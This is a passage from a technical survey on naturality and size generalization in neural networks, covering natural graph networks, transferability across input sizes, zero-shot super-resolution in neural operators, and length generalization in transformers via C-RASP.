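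Equivariance is a special case because, as Gavranović and colleagues explain, a group is a category with one object, whose maps are the group's elements. The functors F and G then describe how the group acts on inputs and outputs. The family has only one function, f, and the square becomes f(gx) = ρ(g)f(x). Compatible functions across input sizes, covered in the next section, satisfy the same square with one object for each size.

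Anyone claiming naturality has to specify the maps, just as anyone claiming invariance has to specify the group. If the category contains only identity maps, which change nothing, every family of functions is natural, including the program that reverses numbers and sorts words. Adding more maps makes the condition stricter.

Irreversible maps can also force a component to ignore information. Suppose a classifier must give the same answer before and after we replace two sensor readings with their average. Its answer can then depend only on the average, so it must be the same for (1, 3) and (2, 2), even if the difference between these pairs matters for the task.

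### Graph networks with different weights for different graphs

Computers store graphs with numbered nodes, but the numbering is arbitrary. Designers usually deal with this by making each layer equivariant under all renumberings and using the same layer for all graphs with n nodes. de Haan, Cohen and Welling (2020), in *Natural Graph Networks*, show that this is stricter than necessary. Their objects are graphs, and their maps are *isomorphisms*, renumberings that turn one graph into another while preserving its connections. Each graph G can have its own layer K_G, as long as every isomorphism φ from G to G′ satisfies

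ρ′(φ)K_G = K_G′ρ(φ),

where ρ(φ) and ρ′(φ) rearrange the input and output features. Isomorphic graphs must therefore have matching layers, and K_G must commute with every renumbering that leaves G's connections unchanged.

All six renumberings of a triangle's nodes preserve its connections, so an equivariant linear layer with one value at each node has the form aI + b11ᵀ, with two free weights. For a three-node path, the only renumbering besides the identity that preserves the connections swaps the two ends, so the corresponding layer has five free weights. The two graphs are not isomorphic, so naturality does not link the weights of their layers.

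This freedom makes learning harder, because what a network learns on one graph need not carry over to others. The practical version therefore works with the neighbourhood around each connection, but neighbourhoods rarely match exactly in irregular graphs such as social networks. So de Haan and colleagues use a small second network, with the same weights for every neighbourhood, to compute the message sent along each connection from the structure around it. This second network is equivariant under renumbering, so the naturality condition still holds.

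De Haan and colleagues tested one natural network on handwritten digits projected onto an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. It classified 98.82% correctly, compared with 96.17% for a simple graph network that treats all neighbours alike. Neither accuracy changed when they applied random symmetries of the icosahedron. The version with a message network ranked first or second on five of seven collections of graphs, but eleventh on one. It could also tell apart 15 highly regular graphs that two other networks could not.

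Natural graph networks replace a single symmetry group with many graphs and the reversible maps (isomorphisms) between them. Placing a small graph inside a larger one is not an isomorphism, so the naturality condition does not cover it.

### Building networks for irreversible maps

Gavranović and colleagues want a single theory that covers both the constraints on a network and its implementation. Lists illustrate how this goes beyond groups. A list is either empty or a first entry followed by a shorter list, and a function can follow the same construction:

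f(empty) = s, and f(first entry, rest) = u(first entry, f(rest)).

With s = 0 and addition as u, this computes the sum. With a learned u, it is a recurrent network, which applies the same update at every entry. The update can discard information, so the construction does not require a group. The term "categorical deep learning" can cover more than uniformity across inputs. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (Crescenzi, 2024) also surveys categorical models of training and diagrams of architectures.

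Another approach makes the network a functor, so its output for a combined input follows from its outputs for the parts. *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types* (2026) reports that such networks outperformed networks without this property. It also gives computer-checked proofs that the property holds for all weights and all input lengths.

Maruyama's category-equivariant networks build in naturality for a chosen category. Each layer sums information along all the maps into an object, with weights restricted so that the naturality square commutes. Maruyama proved that, under certain technical conditions, these networks can approximate every continuous family of functions that makes the square commute. The design therefore excludes only functions that break this condition, but the theorem does not show that training will find a good approximation.

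*Learning with Category-Equivariant Architectures for Human Activity Recognition* (Maruyama, 2025) applied the idea to motion sensors in phones. The category combines time shifts and changes in sensor strength with a hierarchy from single axes to whole sensors to the full signal. On test recordings with random shifts, strengths and rotations, the network had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.73. A convolutional network that handled only time shifts scored 0.42, and a plain one scored 0.12. All the changes in this test were reversible, so the result does not show whether the irreversible part of the category helped.

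A later benchmark, in *Foundations of Equivariant Deep Learning* (Maruyama, 2026), uses recordings from sensors on the torso, arms and legs of 18 people. It includes an irreversible map that merges the two arm sensors into one and the two leg sensors into another. A network designed to give consistent answers when sensors are merged identified 97.8% of activities in people it had not trained on, compared with 63.3% for a transformer and 49.3% for a convolutional recurrent network.

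These figures are weak evidence that naturality helps. The benchmark's designers made three of the six activities differ only in how arm and leg movements relate to each other, which favours a network that aligns the sensors. That network also used the known rotations between sensors, while its competitors did not. All the scores come from the full set of five sensors, so they do not measure consistency under merging.

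### Scoring naturality between a brain and a network

Naturality gives testers a precise condition, but researchers have tested few trained systems against it. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (Kamitani, 2026) is one exception. It measures approximate naturality between brain activity and image networks by testing whether the same change between images, such as from an object to an animal, has corresponding effects in both. The test compares making the change in the brain activity and then translating the result into network features with translating first and then making the change in the network.

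The data came from brain scans of five people looking at photographs, and from three image networks given the same photographs. A separate model, called the proxy, described each change as the difference Δ between its features for two images. Using 1,200 images, Kamitani fitted linear maps Φ_B from the proxy to the brain, Φ_M from the proxy to the network, and η from the brain to the network. If the square commutes, then

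η(Φ_B(Δ)) = Φ_M(Δ).

The score is the average distance between the two sides, divided by the average distance after random re-pairing of the changes. Kamitani also computed the score with a translator from the network to the brain, and averaged the two results. A score of 0 means the square commutes exactly, and 1 means the two sides match no better than random pairs. The test used all 2,450 ordered pairs of 50 new images.

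To study one property, such as animacy (whether an image shows something living), Kamitani kept only the part of Δ along that property's direction in the proxy. The table shows scores averaged over all brain regions, networks and layers, first for three proxies together and then for one of them, DreamSim.

| Property | All three proxies | DreamSim only |
|---|---|---|
| brightness | 0.61 | 0.45 |
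| fineness of detail | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| curvedness | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| strength of texture | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| real-world size | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| animacy | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Animacy had the lowest pooled score in all five people. But the pooled scores include proxies that failed a check of whether they represented the property. DreamSim was the only proxy to pass for all six properties, and with it, animacy scored 0.03 lower than texture, which is less than the typical variation between people.

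The pattern across brain regions is stronger evidence. Animacy and size matched best between higher visual regions and late network layers, while brightness and fineness of detail matched best between early regions and early layers. None of 10,000 random reassignments of the properties produced a contrast this strong. The pattern also held in the other four people, whose data Kamitani analysed only after using the first person's data to settle the method.

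The absolute scores are harder to interpret. In a simulation with five known factors, a model that kept only position scored about 0.02 for position and 0.57 for the three factors it had lost. A common similarity measure gave this model the same 0.99 as a model that kept everything. But a model that kept none of the factors scored about 0.58 instead of 1, so a score well below 1 does not prove that two systems share a transformation. The simulation is too simple to provide a threshold for brain data.

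The large number of image pairs also adds less evidence than it seems to, because all the fitted maps are linear and every change in one property is a multiple of the same direction. The score for that property therefore depends mainly on whether two directions agree. Kamitani calls naturality an analogy here because the fitted changes do not have to combine as the maps in a category do. The photographs also differed in many ways at once, and Kamitani calls for brain recordings with controlled changes to what people see.

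## Does a component trained at one size compute the same function at another?

Many networks accept inputs of any size. For example, a network that sums a learned function over every entry of its input uses the same weights for ten entries as for ten thousand, and a graph network applies the same update at every node. Developers can therefore train on small inputs, which are easier to produce and label, and run the network on large ones. But the network may not apply the same rule to large inputs as to small ones. To test whether it does, we must first decide which large inputs count as equivalent to a given small one.

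### Matching small inputs with large ones

*On Transferring Transferability* (Levin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) builds its theory on this choice. For lists, it considers two ways to match sizes. *Duplication* repeats every entry the same number of times, so (1, 3) corresponds to (1, 1, 3, 3). *Zero-padding* adds zeros at the end, so (1, 3) corresponds to (1, 3, 0, 0).

A family of functions, with one function fₙ for each size n, is *compatible* if corresponding inputs always have corresponding outputs. If E enlarges an input from size n to size N, and E′ enlarges the output in the same way, this means

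f_N(E(x)) = E′(fₙ(x)).

This is the naturality square from the previous section. Each fₙ must also respect reordering. When the output is a single number, E′ leaves it unchanged, so the function must simply return the same number for both inputs. Three common functions behave differently:

| Function | (1, 3) | Duplicated: (1, 1, 3, 3) | Padded: (1, 3, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sum | 4 | 8 | 4 |
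| mean | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| maximum | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The sum is compatible with zero-padding, and the mean is compatible with duplication. The maximum is compatible with duplication but not with zero-padding, because adding zeros to (−1, −3) raises the maximum from −1 to 0.

The right function depends on the task. If the entries are parcel weights and the output is the total weight of the shipment, adding an empty parcel should not change the output, while duplicating every parcel should double it. Zero-padding and a sum suit this task. If the entries are the ages of people in a survey and the output describes the population, repeating every answer should not change the output, so duplication and a mean are suitable.

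Deep Sets sums a learned function φ of every entry, so it is compatible with zero-padding if φ(0) = 0. Otherwise, every added zero changes the sum. A version that takes the mean is compatible with duplication, as is PointNet, which takes the maximum. A tester can check compatibility by enlarging some inputs and comparing the outputs, without knowing any correct answers.

### Similar inputs of different sizes

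Compatibility only covers large inputs that are exact copies of small ones, which are rare in practice. Two surveys of the same population, one with 100 people and one with 10,000, will contain similar but not identical ages. A useful component should give similar outputs for both. This property is called *transferability*, and defining it requires a way to measure the distance between inputs of different sizes.

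When lists are enlarged by duplication, one can measure the distance between two lists by repeating the entries of each equally until the lengths match, pairing the entries as closely as possible, and averaging the differences. For example, (1, 3) becomes (1, 1, 1, 3, 3, 3) and (1, 2, 3) becomes (1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3). These differ by 1 in two of six places, so the distance is 1/3.

Treating corresponding lists as one object puts lists of all lengths in a single space. Completing this space with the limits of ever longer lists gives the limit space. When lists correspond by duplication and order is ignored, the points of the limit space are probability distributions. For example, the list (1, 3) is the distribution that gives 1 and 3 probability 1/2 each, and a growing random sample approaches the distribution it came from.

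Levin and colleagues define a family of functions as transferable if it extends to a continuous function on this limit space. If that function also changes by at most L times the distance between inputs, then

|f_N(x) − fₙ(y)| ≤ L × distance(x, y)

for any two sizes. The mean satisfies this with L = 1. The maximum does not satisfy it for any L, although it is compatible with duplication. Changing one of a thousand zeros to 100 moves the list by a distance of only 0.1, but it raises the maximum by 100. The maximum is transferable if we measure distance by the largest difference between entries instead of the average difference.

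Compatibility and transferability carry over from layers to networks, as equivariance does. A network is compatible if every linear layer and every nonlinear function between the layers is compatible. It is also transferable if none of these parts can amplify differences increasingly strongly as input size grows.

To see the effect of architecture alone, the researchers ran untrained networks with random weights on increasingly large samples from a normal distribution. The outputs of the sum and maximum networks diverged, because a sum usually grows as terms are added and the largest of n normally distributed numbers grows without limit as n increases. The output of the mean network converged to the value calculated for the whole distribution, with an error that shrank as 1/√n.

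They then trained all three networks on small sets and tested them on larger ones. In one task, the networks estimated mutual information, a statistical property of the distribution behind a sample. The mean network was the most accurate both at the training size and on larger sets. In the other task, each set contained points from a circle, and the networks had to find the greatest distance of any point from the origin. The maximum network did best on this task. All the networks had about the same number of parameters, so the results support matching the architecture to how the correct answer behaves as inputs grow.

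### Graphons, the limits of growing graphs

Duplication can also enlarge graphs. Each node becomes several copies, and two copies are connected if their original nodes were. With two copies of each node, a triangle becomes a graph with six nodes. The share of ordered node pairs that are connected stays at 2/3 (6 of 9 before, 24 of 36 after), where the total includes each node paired with itself.

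The limit of a growing sequence of graphs is called a *graphon*, a function W(u, v) on the unit square that gives the density of connections between positions u and v. A graph with n nodes corresponds to a square divided into n × n blocks, each with the value 0 or 1, and duplicating every node leaves this function unchanged. If every pair of nodes is connected with probability 1/2, the blocks form a finer random pattern as the graph grows, and the graphon approaches the constant 1/2. The *cut distance* makes this convergence precise by comparing how many connections run between any two groups of nodes.

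Compatibility is not enough here either, because a function can be compatible with duplication and still give different results for similar graphs. The average connection weight and the average squared weight are both compatible with duplication. For a graph in which every weight is 1/2, they are 1/2 and 1/4. For a large random graph with the same graphon limit, in which half of the weights are 1 and the rest are 0, both are about 1/2, so only the average weight is similar for the two graphs.

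Levin and colleagues found this pattern in untrained graph networks, using the same two kinds of graph. An existing design, IGN, is incompatible with duplication, and its output changed with size even on graphs whose weights were all 1/2. A modified design, GGNN, is compatible but not continuous. Its output stayed constant on those graphs but did not converge to the same value on random graphs. Further restricting the linear layers made the network transferable, and its outputs approached the same limit for both kinds of graph.

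When trained to measure the density of triangles, this last network was the most accurate on large graphs. A standard graph network did poorly even though it is provably transferable, because it cannot express the function the task requires. Transferability therefore keeps a network's behaviour consistent across sizes but does not guarantee that it is accurate.

Graphons also describe sparse graphs poorly. A junction in a road network has about four roads however large the network is, so the share of junction pairs joined by a road falls towards zero as the network grows. All such networks have the same graphon limit, W = 0, which does not distinguish a regular street grid from an irregular network of lanes.

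### When larger graphs have different neighbourhoods

Graph networks can fail on larger graphs because the surroundings of a typical node change. Yehudai, Fetaya and colleagues (2020) studied message-passing networks, in which every node repeatedly updates its features using those of its neighbours, in *From Local Structures to Size Generalization in Graph Neural Networks*. If all nodes start with the same feature, one layer can distinguish nodes only by their number of neighbours, or degree. Two layers can also use the neighbours' degrees, and so on. The researchers call this information the node's pattern.

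In a random graph with a connection probability of 0.1, a typical node has about ten neighbours if the graph has 100 nodes and about twenty if it has 200. For a network trained on the smaller graphs, the larger ones therefore contain mostly local patterns that were rare or absent in training. Yehudai and colleagues prove that if every test graph contains an unseen pattern, then for any regression task that a message-passing network can solve, there is a slightly deeper network that is perfect on the training graphs and arbitrarily wrong on every test graph. Its weights can be set to give the right output for every pattern seen in training and any other output for unseen patterns.

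The theorem shows only that bad solutions exist, not that training finds them. But training can miss a good solution even in a very simple task, such as counting the connections in a graph. Adding up all the degrees gives twice the number of connections, so a one-layer network can do this for every graph. If the network is linear, its prediction has the form

u × (number of nodes) + v × (sum of degrees),

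and the correct weights are u = 0 and v = 1/2. Now suppose that every training graph has 10 nodes and 4 connections. Any weights with 10u + 8v = 4 fit perfectly. Gradient descent ends at the point on this line closest to its random start, which is almost never the correct one.

Preferring small weights does not help. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is u = 0.4 and v = 0, which counts nodes instead of connections. It predicts 8 for a graph with 20 nodes and 16 connections. Yehudai and colleagues prove that one-layer networks trained on data with too little variety will, with probability 1, reach a solution that does not generalize, and that standard weight penalties do not generally lead to the right one.

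Compatibility would solve this particular problem. Adding an isolated node to a graph creates no connections, so it should not change the prediction. Each isolated node adds u to the prediction, so u must be 0, and the training graphs then determine v = 1/2.

In experiments with artificial graphs, accuracy on larger graphs fell as their patterns became less like those in the training graphs. Also training the network on a task with unlabelled large graphs, designed to teach it their patterns, raised accuracy on large graphs in real datasets by 4% on average. *Looped GNNs Beyond Fixed Depth* (2026) lists later remedies, such as augmentation that discourages a network from relying on graph size.

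Recent networks still do worse on graphs larger than those they were trained on. *Solving Max-Cut to Global Optimality via Feasibility-Preserving Graph Neural Networks* (2026) trains a network to divide the nodes of a graph into two groups with as many connections as possible between them. On random graphs of the training size, 100 nodes, its solutions had a relative gap of 0.60%. The gap grew to 2.5% at 150 nodes and 4.1% at 200. Each pair of nodes was connected with probability 0.1 at every size, so nodes in larger graphs had more neighbours on average. The test therefore does not separate the effect of graph size from the effect of having more neighbours.

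*When do neural ordinary differential equations generalize on complex networks?* (2026) gives evidence that size generalization depends on how evenly connections are spread among a graph's nodes. Its models learn how each node's state changes over time, for instance during an epidemic. They were trained on graphs with 64 nodes and tested on graphs with up to 8,192. The average error usually grew with graph size when a few nodes had far more connections than the rest, and it grew less when connections were spread more evenly. The epidemic model was an exception. It generalized even when connections were uneven, because its node states do not grow with the graph.

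### A guarantee from small graphs to graphs of every size

Under stronger conditions, training on small graphs can guarantee accuracy on all larger ones. In *Which Algorithms Can Graph Neural Networks Learn?*, Wittig, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026) prove this for several classic algorithms, including those for shortest paths and minimum spanning trees. The proof requires a way to measure distance between graphs such that every possible input, whatever its size, is close to some graph in a finite training set. It also requires a limit on how quickly the network's output and the correct answer can change with that distance.

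The proof compares an arbitrary graph x with the nearest training graph x′. If f is the network and f* the correct function, then

|f(x) − f*(x)| ≤ |f(x) − f(x′)| + |f(x′) − f*(x′)| + |f*(x′) − f*(x)|.

Suppose x′ is within 0.01 of x, both functions change by at most twice the distance between inputs, and the training error at x′ is at most 0.01. The three terms are then at most 0.02, 0.01 and 0.02, so the error on x is at most 0.05.

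Training enforces the limit on the network with a penalty that grows when a computable upper bound on the network's rate of change exceeds the known bound for the correct function. This rules out the bad solutions in Yehudai and colleagues' theorem, because a network that is right on x′ and very wrong on a nearby x must change rapidly between them.

The guarantee requires a carefully chosen training set and a network that can approximate the algorithm while staying within the limit. Wittig and colleagues also prove that standard message-passing networks cannot learn some algorithms, and design more expressive networks for them.

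### How many examples are needed across sizes

Even when one rule is correct at every size, learning it for all sizes may take far more data than learning it for one. Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) distinguish three properties in *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*. An architecture is applicable if it accepts inputs of different sizes. A fixed predictor is transferable if its outputs remain stable as the size changes. A learning method achieves statistical size generalization if its error at unseen sizes falls at a known rate as the number of training examples grows.

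To study the third property, they assume that the correct rule is a weighted sum of quantities such as the average entry of a list, the average product of two entries, or the frequency of a small subgraph. The weights are the same at every size. A learner estimates them from n examples of size d and reuses them for all larger inputs.

The learner must choose k, the highest degree of pattern to allow, where an average product of three entries has degree 3. Leaving out patterns of higher degree causes an error B(k), which falls as k grows. Estimating the weights of the q(k) remaining patterns causes an error of roughly q(k)/n, which rises with k. The best k balances these two errors.

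At a fixed size, q(k) grows only as a power of k, but it grows much faster when the size is unlimited. For example, lists of two numbers have 51 independent order-invariant patterns of degree exactly 100. Lists of at least 100 numbers have 190,569,292, which is the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of positive whole numbers. If each element of a set has r features, q(k) grows roughly as exp(Ck^(r/(r+1))) for a constant C. For graphs, q(k) grows even faster, roughly as exp(k log k).

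Suppose that B(k) falls as k^(−τ), so that complex patterns matter less and less, but only gradually. At a fixed size, the error then falls as a power of n. Across all sizes, q(k) must still stay below n, which means k can grow only as a power of log n. For sets, the error becomes

(log n)^(−τ(r+1)/r).

With r = 1 and τ = 1, this is 1/(log n)². Reducing the error tenfold then requires multiplying log n by √10, or about 3.2, so a learner with a million examples would need about 10¹⁹.

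The number of examples needed to reach squared error ε is polynomial in 1/ε at a fixed size and exponential in a power of 1/ε across sizes, but the polynomial can have a high degree. For lists of ten numbers with r = τ = 1, leaving out constants, the number is ε^(−11) at a fixed size and exp(ε^(−1/2)) across sizes. These formulas give 10²² and about 22,000 at ε = 0.01, and 10⁶⁶ and about 10⁴³⁴ at ε = 10⁻⁶. Although the fixed-size formula gives the larger number at ε = 0.01, learning at one size cannot be the harder task, because a learner that is accurate at all larger sizes is also accurate at its own. The exponential separation therefore applies at very small errors and need not appear at the accuracy an application requires.

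The separation disappears for more regular functions. If B(k) falls as exp(−akᵛ), with v above r/(r+1) for sets or above 1 for graphs, the contribution of complex patterns shrinks faster than their number grows, and the error across sizes falls almost as fast as 1/n. B(k) naturally decays this fast for analytic functions, which are extremely smooth, and for functions of local graph structure.

Tahmasebi and Weber prove matching lower bounds, so no other architecture or training method can improve these rates for every rule in the class, though individual rules may be much easier to learn. The theory also assumes that the correct rule carries over exactly from one size to another. If it carries over only approximately, some error remains no matter how many examples the learner sees.

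### Grids of different resolution

In scientific computing, inputs often differ in size because they describe the same thing at different levels of detail. A simulation might store the temperature along a rod at 100 points or at 1,000. Both lists are samples of one continuous function, which is their natural limit as the number of points grows.

*Neural operators* are networks designed to turn one function into another, such as the temperature now into the temperature a minute later. In the design that Kovachki, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Operator*, describe, a layer computes

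output(y) = σ(∫ k(y, x) v(x) dx + b(y)),

where v is the input function, k and b are learned, and σ is a function such as ReLU. On a regular grid, a computer can approximate the integral by an average over the grid points, multiplied by the size of the region. The layer therefore resembles the mean network above, and a finer grid gives a better approximation of the same integral. The widely used *Fourier neural operator* builds k from waves and learns a weight for each frequency.

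Kovachki and colleagues call a model with a fixed number of parameters *discretization-invariant* if it accepts input at any set of points, can produce output at any point, and has an output that converges as the input grid becomes finer. Ordinary convolution fails the third requirement. A filter three pixels wide covers 3% of a row of 100 pixels but 0.3% of a row of 1,000, so its coverage shrinks toward a single point as the grid becomes finer.

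*Zero-shot super-resolution* means training a model with outputs on a coarse grid and then getting accurate outputs on a finer grid without further training. This is more demanding than discretization invariance, though Subedi and Tewari (2026), in *Is Zero-Shot Super-Resolution Possible in Operator Learning?*, point out that researchers sometimes confuse the two. Discretization invariance requires the output to converge as the input grid is refined, while super-resolution requires correct values at points on the output grid where the training data contained none. A model that always returns zero is discretization-invariant, but it is accurate only when the right answer is zero.

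### Why a finer output grid can be impossible

Subedi and Tewari prove that super-resolution can fail for every possible learning method, even when the learner knows each input function at every point. In their example, the correct output for an input function v on the interval from 0 to 1 is

G(v)(y) = s(y) × ∫ x v(x) dx.

The integral is a single number, and s(y) is +1 or −1, chosen independently at random for each grid point y. One training example reveals the sign at every point of the training grid, so the learner can predict perfectly there. It learns nothing about the signs at other points.

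At a new point, the correct value is equally likely to be +I or −I, where I is the integral. The best guess is zero, with a squared error of I². If the input always lies between a and 1, then I is at least a/2, so the squared error is at least a²/4. On a test grid m times as fine, a share 1 − 1/m of the points are new. The average squared error is therefore at least

(a²/4)(1 − 1/m).

For a = 1 and a grid twice as fine, this is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and no amount of training data reduces it. The paper's theorem requires only that the absolute value of v be at least a, but the proof also requires v to stay positive. If v changes sign, the integral can be zero, and then the correct output is zero everywhere.

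A Fourier neural operator trained on this problem with 128 grid points had a relative error of 0.0066 on the same grid. The error rose to 0.96 with 256 points and 1.23 with 512. Perfect predictions at the original points and zeros at the new ones would have given errors of about 0.71 with 256 points and 0.87 with 512, so the network's values between the training points were worse than zeros.

Random signs are an extreme case, but sharp jumps also occur in physics. Subedi and Tewari trained the same kind of network on a version of Burgers' equation in which smooth waves steepen into shocks. The network's relative error was 0.058 on the training grid of 128 points, 0.161 with 256 points and 0.205 with 512, and the errors were concentrated near the shocks.

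Super-resolution becomes possible if outputs cannot change too much between neighbouring grid points. The condition, called *Hölder continuity*, is that every output function w satisfies

|w(y₁) − w(y₂)| ≤ c|y₁ − y₂|^α

for fixed numbers c and α, with α between 0 and 1 (1 included). Both the correct outputs and the model's outputs must satisfy it. For evenly spaced points on a line, with N points in the training grid, the average squared error on any finer grid that contains the training points is then at most

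2 × (error on the training grid) + 8c²/N^(2α).

With c = 1, α = 1 and N = 128, the second term is about 0.0005. It does not grow with the test grid's resolution, so the training grid's resolution limits accuracy.

Solutions of many diffusion and steady-state equations satisfy the condition, which helps explain why other researchers have often reported successful super-resolution. Fourier neural operators also satisfy it under mild assumptions, but c depends on their learned weights. If c is large, the guarantee is weak, and the output may oscillate between the training points.

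### Tests of Fourier neural operators

Sakarvadia, Hegazy and colleagues (2025), in *The False Promise of Zero-Shot Super-Resolution in Machine-Learned Operators*, tested Fourier neural operators on three standard problems, including Darcy flow, which describes a fluid seeping through a porous material. They trained a separate model at each of four resolutions and tested each one at all four. The table shows the mean squared error for Darcy flow in units of 10⁻⁴, averaged over three training runs.

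| Training resolution | Tested at 16 | Tested at 32 | Tested at 64 | Tested at 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 | 6.8 | 12 | 20 |
| 32 | 8.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 64 | 14 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| 128 | 18 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Each model did best at the resolution it was trained on, and it also beat the other models there. The model trained at 16 points per side had more than five times its usual error when tested at 128, and the model trained at 128 had almost seven times its usual error when tested at 16. Discretization invariance is compatible with these results, because it describes the limit of ever finer grids, and a grid with 16 points per side may be far from that limit.

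A finer grid samples the same waves at more points and can also represent finer waves that the coarse grid could not. Sakarvadia and colleagues tested these two changes separately, and the models failed both tests. In the first test, they removed all fine detail from the data and varied only the number of grid points. In the second, they kept the grid fixed and varied the amount of detail.

The second failure is easier to explain, because the training data contained no examples of the finer waves. In the first test, the underlying functions contained the same waves at every resolution, but the models added fine waves that should not have been there. This is direct evidence that a trained model can accept several resolutions yet compute noticeably different functions at them. Nonlinear functions that reduce aliasing did not solve the problem.

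Two other proposed remedies fell short. Adding a penalty for violating the physical equations made the models less accurate, even at the training resolution. The other remedy converts every input to a fixed resolution, runs the network, and converts the result back. It predicted coarse waves well but could not accurately produce waves too fine for that resolution. Its average error was low on turbulent flow, where coarse waves carry most of the energy, but not on Darcy flow.

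Training on a mixture of resolutions worked better. Mixing two resolutions mainly improved accuracy at those two, while mixing all four improved it across the whole range. Most of the examples could be coarse. For Darcy flow, one mostly coarse mixture took up 96% less memory than a dataset at the highest resolution and reduced training time from 20 minutes to 3. The developer still needs some examples at every resolution where the model will run, so this is no longer zero-shot super-resolution.

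## Do transformers apply a learned rule to longer inputs?

Transformers, the networks behind language models, can also process inputs longer than any they saw in training. Information passes between positions through *attention*. In a language model, each position i gives itself and every earlier position j a score sᵢⱼ, computed from the features at both. It then averages the features at those positions, using the weights

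wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (sum over k ≤ i of exp(sᵢₖ)).

By itself, this average ignores order. Most transformers therefore use a *positional encoding*, which adds information about the position of each token (a word or piece of a word) or the distance between tokens. Some transformers omit it because preventing each position from attending to later ones already provides some information about order.

Longer inputs cause two problems. If a model learns a separate encoding for each position and trains on at most 50 tokens, its encoding for position 51 is never trained. Attention also spreads over more tokens. If the one relevant token has a score of 5 and all the others have 0, it gets 75% of the weight among 50 tokens but only 3% among 5,000. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which models with 50 million to 3 billion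 parameters trained on adding 15-digit numbers and could not add 20-digit ones. Transferability for sets and graphs follows from the architecture, but a transformer's success on longer inputs also depends heavily on the task.

### One program for every length

Complexity theory distinguishes precisely between one rule for all input lengths and a separate rule for each. A Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates, has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem at every length takes a family of circuits, one per length. In a *nonuniform* family, the circuits need not be related. The circuit for length 10 could compute a majority vote and the one for length 11 something else. Such a family can even solve some problems that no algorithm can. If a problem has only one yes-or-no question per length, each circuit can have its answer wired in. A family is *uniform* if one short program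 produces the circuit for length n from n. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, note that some theorems comparing transformers with circuits require uniformity and others do not.

Length generalization requires a transformer trained on short inputs to learn one rule that works at every length, even though a separate method for each length could fit the same training data.

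The analogy is especially close for transformers with a learned encoding for each position. A longer maximum input requires more weights, so each maximum length strictly needs a different transformer. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) therefore ask whether a sequence of transformers, trained for longer and longer inputs, converges to one algorithm.

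### Majority has a counting program and parity does not

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) conjectured that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that a simple RASP-L program can solve. RASP-L is a programming language whose operations a transformer can carry out, and it tightly restricts the use of position. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) lists counting, sorting, finding the most frequent item and copying a list without repeats as tasks that fit the conjecture. Addition, parity and copying lists with repeats had no known RASP-L program, and ordinary transformers did not generalize on them. Fan and colleagues got better results on such tasks with a transformer that repeats the same layers, taking more steps for harder inputs.

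RASP-L had no complete formal definition, which made it hard to prove that a task has no program. Researchers now mostly use C-RASP, a language that Yang and Chiang (2024) introduced in *Counting Like Transformers*. A C-RASP program computes whole numbers and true-or-false values at each position. In its basic form, it moves information between positions only through *prefix counts*, such as the number of a's so far, which it can add, subtract and compare. For example, this program decides whether a string has more a's than b's:

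- A(i) = the number of a's in positions 1 to i
- B(i) = the number of b's in positions 1 to i
- M(i) = true if A(i) > B(i), and false otherwise

The last value of M is the answer. For the string abbaa, A is 1, 1, 1, 2, 3 and B is 0, 1, 2, 2, 2, so M ends as true. These three lines work for every length. They also compile into a transformer, because attention with equal weights gives the share of a's so far, and comparing two shares gives the same result as comparing two counts.

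Parity is whether the number of a's in a string is even. The basic language cannot express it, even for strings that contain only a's. On such a string, the test "is this an a?" is always true, so its count grows by one per position. Sums and differences of such counts also change at a steady rate, so a comparison between two of them eventually stops switching between true and false. Counting the results of that comparison gives a number that eventually changes at a steady rate too, and the same argument applies to each later step of the program. Every true-or-false value therefore eventually stops changing, but parity changes with each added a.

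An extended version of C-RASP can also test whether a position is odd or even, which solves this special case because the position equals the number of a's. Huang and colleagues prove that the extended version still cannot compute parity when b's can appear between the a's.

### How long must the training inputs be?

Huang and colleagues analyse an idealized learner. For each n, it considers transformers for inputs of up to n tokens that are correct on all inputs of up to n/2 tokens, and chooses one with almost the lowest complexity, a measure that includes the number of layers, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. They prove that if the task has a program in the extended C-RASP, then from some n onwards the chosen transformer is correct on every input of up to n tokens. This is because the limit on complexity leaves finitely many candidate algorithms, and each wrong one makes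 a mistake at some finite length, so the learner rejects it once n/2 reaches that length.

Transformers trained in the ordinary way followed the same pattern in experiments that used strings of up to 50 symbols for training and up to 150 for testing. They generalized on the 13 of 17 pattern-recognition tasks that had a C-RASP program and failed on the tasks that provably had none.

The theorem does not give the length at which generalization begins. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derived the first bounds on this length, for idealized transformers with one or two layers. Given a long input x, they construct a short input z that has nearly the same effect on both the trained transformer f and the correct one g. For instance, if the output depends only on the proportion of a's, a string of 1,000 symbols can replace one of a million.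 If f and g agree on short inputs, they must therefore nearly agree on x. Wittig and colleagues used the same kind of comparison for graphs.

The required training length grows with the size of the weights, the number of different tokens and the desired accuracy. In experiments, the error levelled off as inputs grew longer, and it did so at a lower value when the training inputs were longer.

Yang and colleagues prove that the training length required for C-RASP programs can grow faster than any computable function of the program's size, even for programs that nest one count inside another only once. Their proof represents whole numbers by counts of letters. For example, a program can enforce x · y = z by requiring y blocks that each contain x copies of the letter z. In this way, they can turn any polynomial equation into a C-RASP program that accepts some string exactly when the equation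 has a whole-number solution.

Suppose a computable bound existed. If this program differed from one that rejects every string, the two would differ on some string within the bound. Checking all those strings would therefore reveal whether the equation has a solution, but mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can decide this for all such equations, so no computable bound exists. Izzo and colleagues' bound for two layers does not contradict this result, because their transformers cannot change their outputs abruptly and so cannot run every C-RASP program.

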